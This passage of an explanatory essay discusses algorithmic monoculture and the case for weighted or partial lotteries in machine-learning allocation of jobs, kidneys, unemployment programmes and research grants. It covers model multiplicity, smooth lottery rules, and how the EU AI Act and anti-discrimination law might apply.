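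They define algorithmic pluralism as a state in which no algorithm, or set of algorithms, is such a bottleneck. Having many vendors may help, but it isn't sufficient, because ten models that all favour the same people leave the bottleneck in place. Nor is it necessary. In an imaginary society where a single algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year, everyone has other chances. A regulator who accepted this definition would look at who gets through over time instead of counting vendors. The pymetrics games would have been a fairly strict bottleneck but not a pervasive one, since most applicants in the records faced them only once.

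### Chances, jobs and human attention

Creel says that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if the model's score puts the application in front of a person. Hedden and Raghavan reject this and count only who gets the jobs. They point out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began, and an applicant likewise has a chance while preparing the application. They concede that an interview gives people practice and confidence, and that human consideration might be good in itself. But they think that consideration is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job and never learns how far the application went.

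The sports comparison works well for a first application but less well for a tenth if the vendor reuses the same test results in similar models, because a team's past results don't carry over to a new season. A recruiter may also learn something missing from the model's data, such as that the applicant was ill on the day of the test, so human attention can change who gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan study firms that hire entirely by algorithm, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is harmless, milder forms probably are too. Counting jobs is still sensible, but a model without recruiters leaves out their effect on who gets those jobs.

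They next reply that a single system can randomise, and that separate systems might not. If each firm has its own fixed model and the firms hire in a fixed order, every applicant's result is as predetermined as it would be under one shared model. Both points are correct, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* makes the first one too. But a vendor that randomises its scores must do so separately for each employer. If it randomises once and sends the same scores to ten employers, every applicant has a chance at the start, but the losers are still refused by all ten.

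Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that separate models would spread jobs more evenly over the years. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B misses out again. If the firms share one ranking, they hire the top two people, so whenever a new person is at the bottom, a new person misses out. Variety among models therefore doesn't guarantee that different people miss out over time. But the shared ranking only has this advantage if people can climb off the bottom, which they can't do if the model relies on things they cannot change.

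### A lottery weighted by claims

The philosopher John Broome's 1990 account of fairness supports lotteries even when some people deserve a good more than others. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies it to algorithms. For Broome, fairness is about *claims*, the reasons why someone is owed a good, such as need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should go from an even chance to none. So the odds should rise with the strength of the claim, and nobody with a claim should have odds of zero.

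Suppose the three applicants' scores measure their claims. The scores add up to 1.98, so the first applicant, who scored 0.80, has a chance of 0.80/1.98, or 40.4 per cent. The expected quality of the choice is the sum of each applicant's chance multiplied by their score.

| How the employer fills the place | Odds for 0.80 | Odds for 0.78 | Odds for 0.40 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.800 |
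| Weighted lottery among all three | 40.4% | 39.4% | 20.2% | 0.711 |
| Weighted lottery between the top two | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0% | 0.790 |

Across 1,000 such places, the full lottery would give the employer 89 fewer good candidates than always taking the highest score, and the smaller lottery between the top two would give it 10 fewer. The third applicant accounts for about 81 of the 89. If five employers faced the same three people and each held its own draw between the top two, the second applicant would miss all five shortlists only 3 per cent of the time. The third would always miss all five, compared with 32 per cent of the time under the full lottery.

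The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be terrible for the second patient to win it. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore also propose a *partial lottery*, in which people with the strongest claims get places outright, those with the weakest get none, and a weighted draw among those near the cut-off fills the remaining places.

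Hedden and Raghavan question whether unequal claims call for a lottery. They say that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries to such claims, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. This is more convincing than Broome's view when the scores are 0.80 and 0.40. It is less helpful when they are 0.80 and 0.78, because nobody knows whose claim is stronger. The applicant with the higher score still has a 61 per cent chance of having the stronger claim, which is a good reason to choose them in a single decision. But if many employers follow the same ranking, they will all refuse an applicant whom the model wrongly puts second.

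Hedden and Raghavan also argue that, even if Broome is right, giving one person certainty may be closer to the fair chances than giving everyone a middling chance. If the fair chances are 90 and 10 per cent, for example, certainty for the first person is closer than a coin toss. This is true between two people only when the stronger claimant's fair chance is above 75 per cent, which in a weighted lottery means a claim more than three times as strong as the other's. For the three applicants here, even a draw with equal odds would give each person a chance within 14 percentage points of Broome's odds, while always taking the highest score gives the first applicant 60 points more than Broome's odds would.

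Jain, Creel and Wilson recommend lotteries only when a good is scarce and people's claims to it must be weighed against each other, as with jobs and kidneys. A criminal court should judge each defendant separately, so drawing lots there would be unjust. The amount of randomness should also depend on how uncertain the predictions are. According to MIT News' *Study*, Wilson gives the example of two kidney patients whose projected lifespans differ by only five years, a difference that is hard to measure. Inconsistent human decisions don't already amount to a fair lottery, because nobody has matched the odds to people's claims, and prejudice can repeatedly lower the odds for the same groups.

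To measure how much accuracy a lottery would lose, the three researchers used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. They imagined a programme with room for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the programme took the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those chosen were people it was meant for, averaged over three types of model. Giving half the places to the people with the highest predicted risk and filling the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. In separate simulations with invented claims, the share of people refused by every decision-maker fell by more than 20 per cent when 2 per cent of expected quality was given up, as long as there were at least three decision-makers. Those simulations let one person win several times, as with interviews. Fewer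 people would benefit with jobs, because each place can go to only one person.

Uncertain predictions don't by themselves eliminate this small loss, although Jain, Creel and Wilson suggest that uncertainty may make it an illusion. If the scores are right on average, an applicant at 0.80 is still better than one at 0.78 by an average of 0.02, however large the errors. A draw between the two loses nothing only if the order of their scores carries no information.

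### Equally accurate models that disagree

One way to find out is to train the model again. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of the training data, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. In an example from Creel and Hellman, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either, yet the choice determines whether Alice or Juan gets on the shortlist. If a vendor sells just one of the models, the same person is left off the shortlist at every client. Picking one of the two models at random for each decision gives both Alice and Juan a chance without reducing accuracy.

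Jain, Creel and Wilson use such disagreements to decide who should enter the draw. They trained 11 versions of each model on random halves of the Swiss training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's odds depended on how many versions had chosen them. With a random forest, a common type of model, the draw filled 32 per cent of the places from 15 per cent of the people. The share of correct choices fell from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. A draw of the same size among the people closest to the cut-off reduced it to 63.7 per cent, so closeness to the cut-off is an imperfect guide to which cases are uncertain.

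The ranking of the top two applicants could be tested in the same way. If equally accurate models rank the second ahead of the first about half the time, the gap of 0.02 is probably an accident of training, and almost nothing is lost by choosing between them by lottery. If nearly all the models rank the first ahead, the evidence for a real difference is stronger, though the same error in the data could have affected them all.

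*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this last possibility limits lotteries among models. The study used a partly synthetic version of the hospital records behind Obermeyer and colleagues' work on health scores. Each simulation chose from 1,000 patients, who counted as qualified if they would have enough chronic illnesses the following year. Several training methods each produced hundreds of equally good models, but any two models from the same method gave about 95 per cent of patients the same result, so they would fill only about 25 of 250 places differently. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of the qualified patients were not selected by any model.

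Jain and colleagues compare this with all the selections that would have included equally many qualified patients, where two selections picked at random agree about only 75 per cent of people. That standard is too strict for the models, because a hospital can't identify those selections until it knows who fell ill. But the patients whom no model chose are a problem. A lottery among models helps only people whom some of the models favour. People whom every model underrates because of the data need a different test or a person to look at their case.

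### Partial lotteries for research grants

Research funders already use partial lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, among others. Reviewers usually sort proposals into three groups, and the funder accepts the best, rejects the worst and draws lots with equal odds among the rest. Several funders say this saves time. Near the funding line, panels no longer need to argue about proposals of nearly equal quality, which they probably couldn't rank reliably.

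The British Academy awards its Small Research Grants by a draw among applications that its fellows judge good enough. About 60 per cent pass this check. The number of applications has risen by about 70 per cent since the draw began, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round reported. The draw may attract people who expected to lose under the old system, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to it. If the number of grants stays the same, more people now apply without getting one. The figures also don't show whether the funded research is better or worse.

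Lotteries with three groups undermine their own purpose, because they replace the sharp line between acceptance and rejection with new ones at the edges of the draw. Suppose an employer holds an equal draw among everyone who scores within 0.1 of the best applicant. If two applicants score 0.80 and 0.78, a third has no chance with 0.69 but a one-in-three chance with 0.70. Goldberg and colleagues tested two more elaborate designs, which account for uncertainty in the reviews, on real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences. Changing one review by a single point could still change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

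Their remedy is to make the chance rise in proportion to the score:

chance = slope × score + a constant,

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1. The constant is the same for everyone and makes the chances add up to the number of places. With a slope of 2 and scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.40, the constant is −1.08. The first two applicants get chances of 52 and 48 per cent, and the third gets none. Expected quality is 0.790, as in the lottery between the top two, but there is no sudden jump. If the third applicant's score were 0.69, the chance would be 20 per cent, and at 0.70 it would be 21 per cent.

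This rule also treats like cases alike in an exact sense, because two people's chances never differ by more than the slope multiplied by the difference in their scores. Goldberg and colleagues cite a proof that no other rule meeting that condition achieves higher expected quality. Someone still has to choose the slope. A slope of 1 would give the applicant at 0.40 a 7 per cent chance and lower expected quality to 0.762, while a very steep slope would bring back the rule that the highest score always wins.

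A smooth rule may conflict with another reasonable demand, that a clearly worse proposal should never win while a clearly better one loses. If reviewers could measure quality almost exactly, this demand would require a strict ranking, and a tiny change in a score could then reverse a decision. Reviewers may also adjust their scores to influence a lottery, a possibility raised in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For example, a reviewer who would otherwise have given a good proposal 8 out of 10 might give it 10 so that it wins without entering the draw.

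### Whether the law allows a draw

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The duty does not yet apply, so no court has interpreted it. On a natural reading, it requires steady performance but not the same answer for the same person every time. A lottery with stable, documented odds could meet that requirement, especially if the operator keeps the random numbers so that an auditor can repeat each draw. A model that gives repeatable answers could still fail if an update made it much less accurate. An LLM whose verdicts vary for unplanned reasons would be harder to defend than a lottery, because nobody chose its odds and its operator may not know them.

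For many high-risk decisions, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. American lenders that refuse credit must state their specific reasons. Telling applicants only that they lost a draw would be true but would not explain why they were in it. According to Creel and Hellman, explanations can expose forbidden reasons such as race, show people what to improve and let them correct false information. A lender could serve all these purposes by telling applicants their score, what lowered it, their odds in the draw and its result. Someone who had a 48 per cent chance because their record wrongly showed a bankruptcy could then dispute the record and ask for a new decision.

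Discrimination law may restrict lotteries among models more tightly. Jain, Wang and colleagues explain that in American lending, housing and employment, a company whose model disadvantages one group can be liable if an equally effective alternative would discriminate less, and that courts have sometimes expected companies to search for one. A company that found 100 equally accurate models and picked one at random for each decision would have to explain why it didn't always use the least discriminatory one. If it did, the people that model underrated would again be refused every time. The company could still score everyone with that model and hold a lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores, but it would need to check that the lottery didn't widen the gap between groups.
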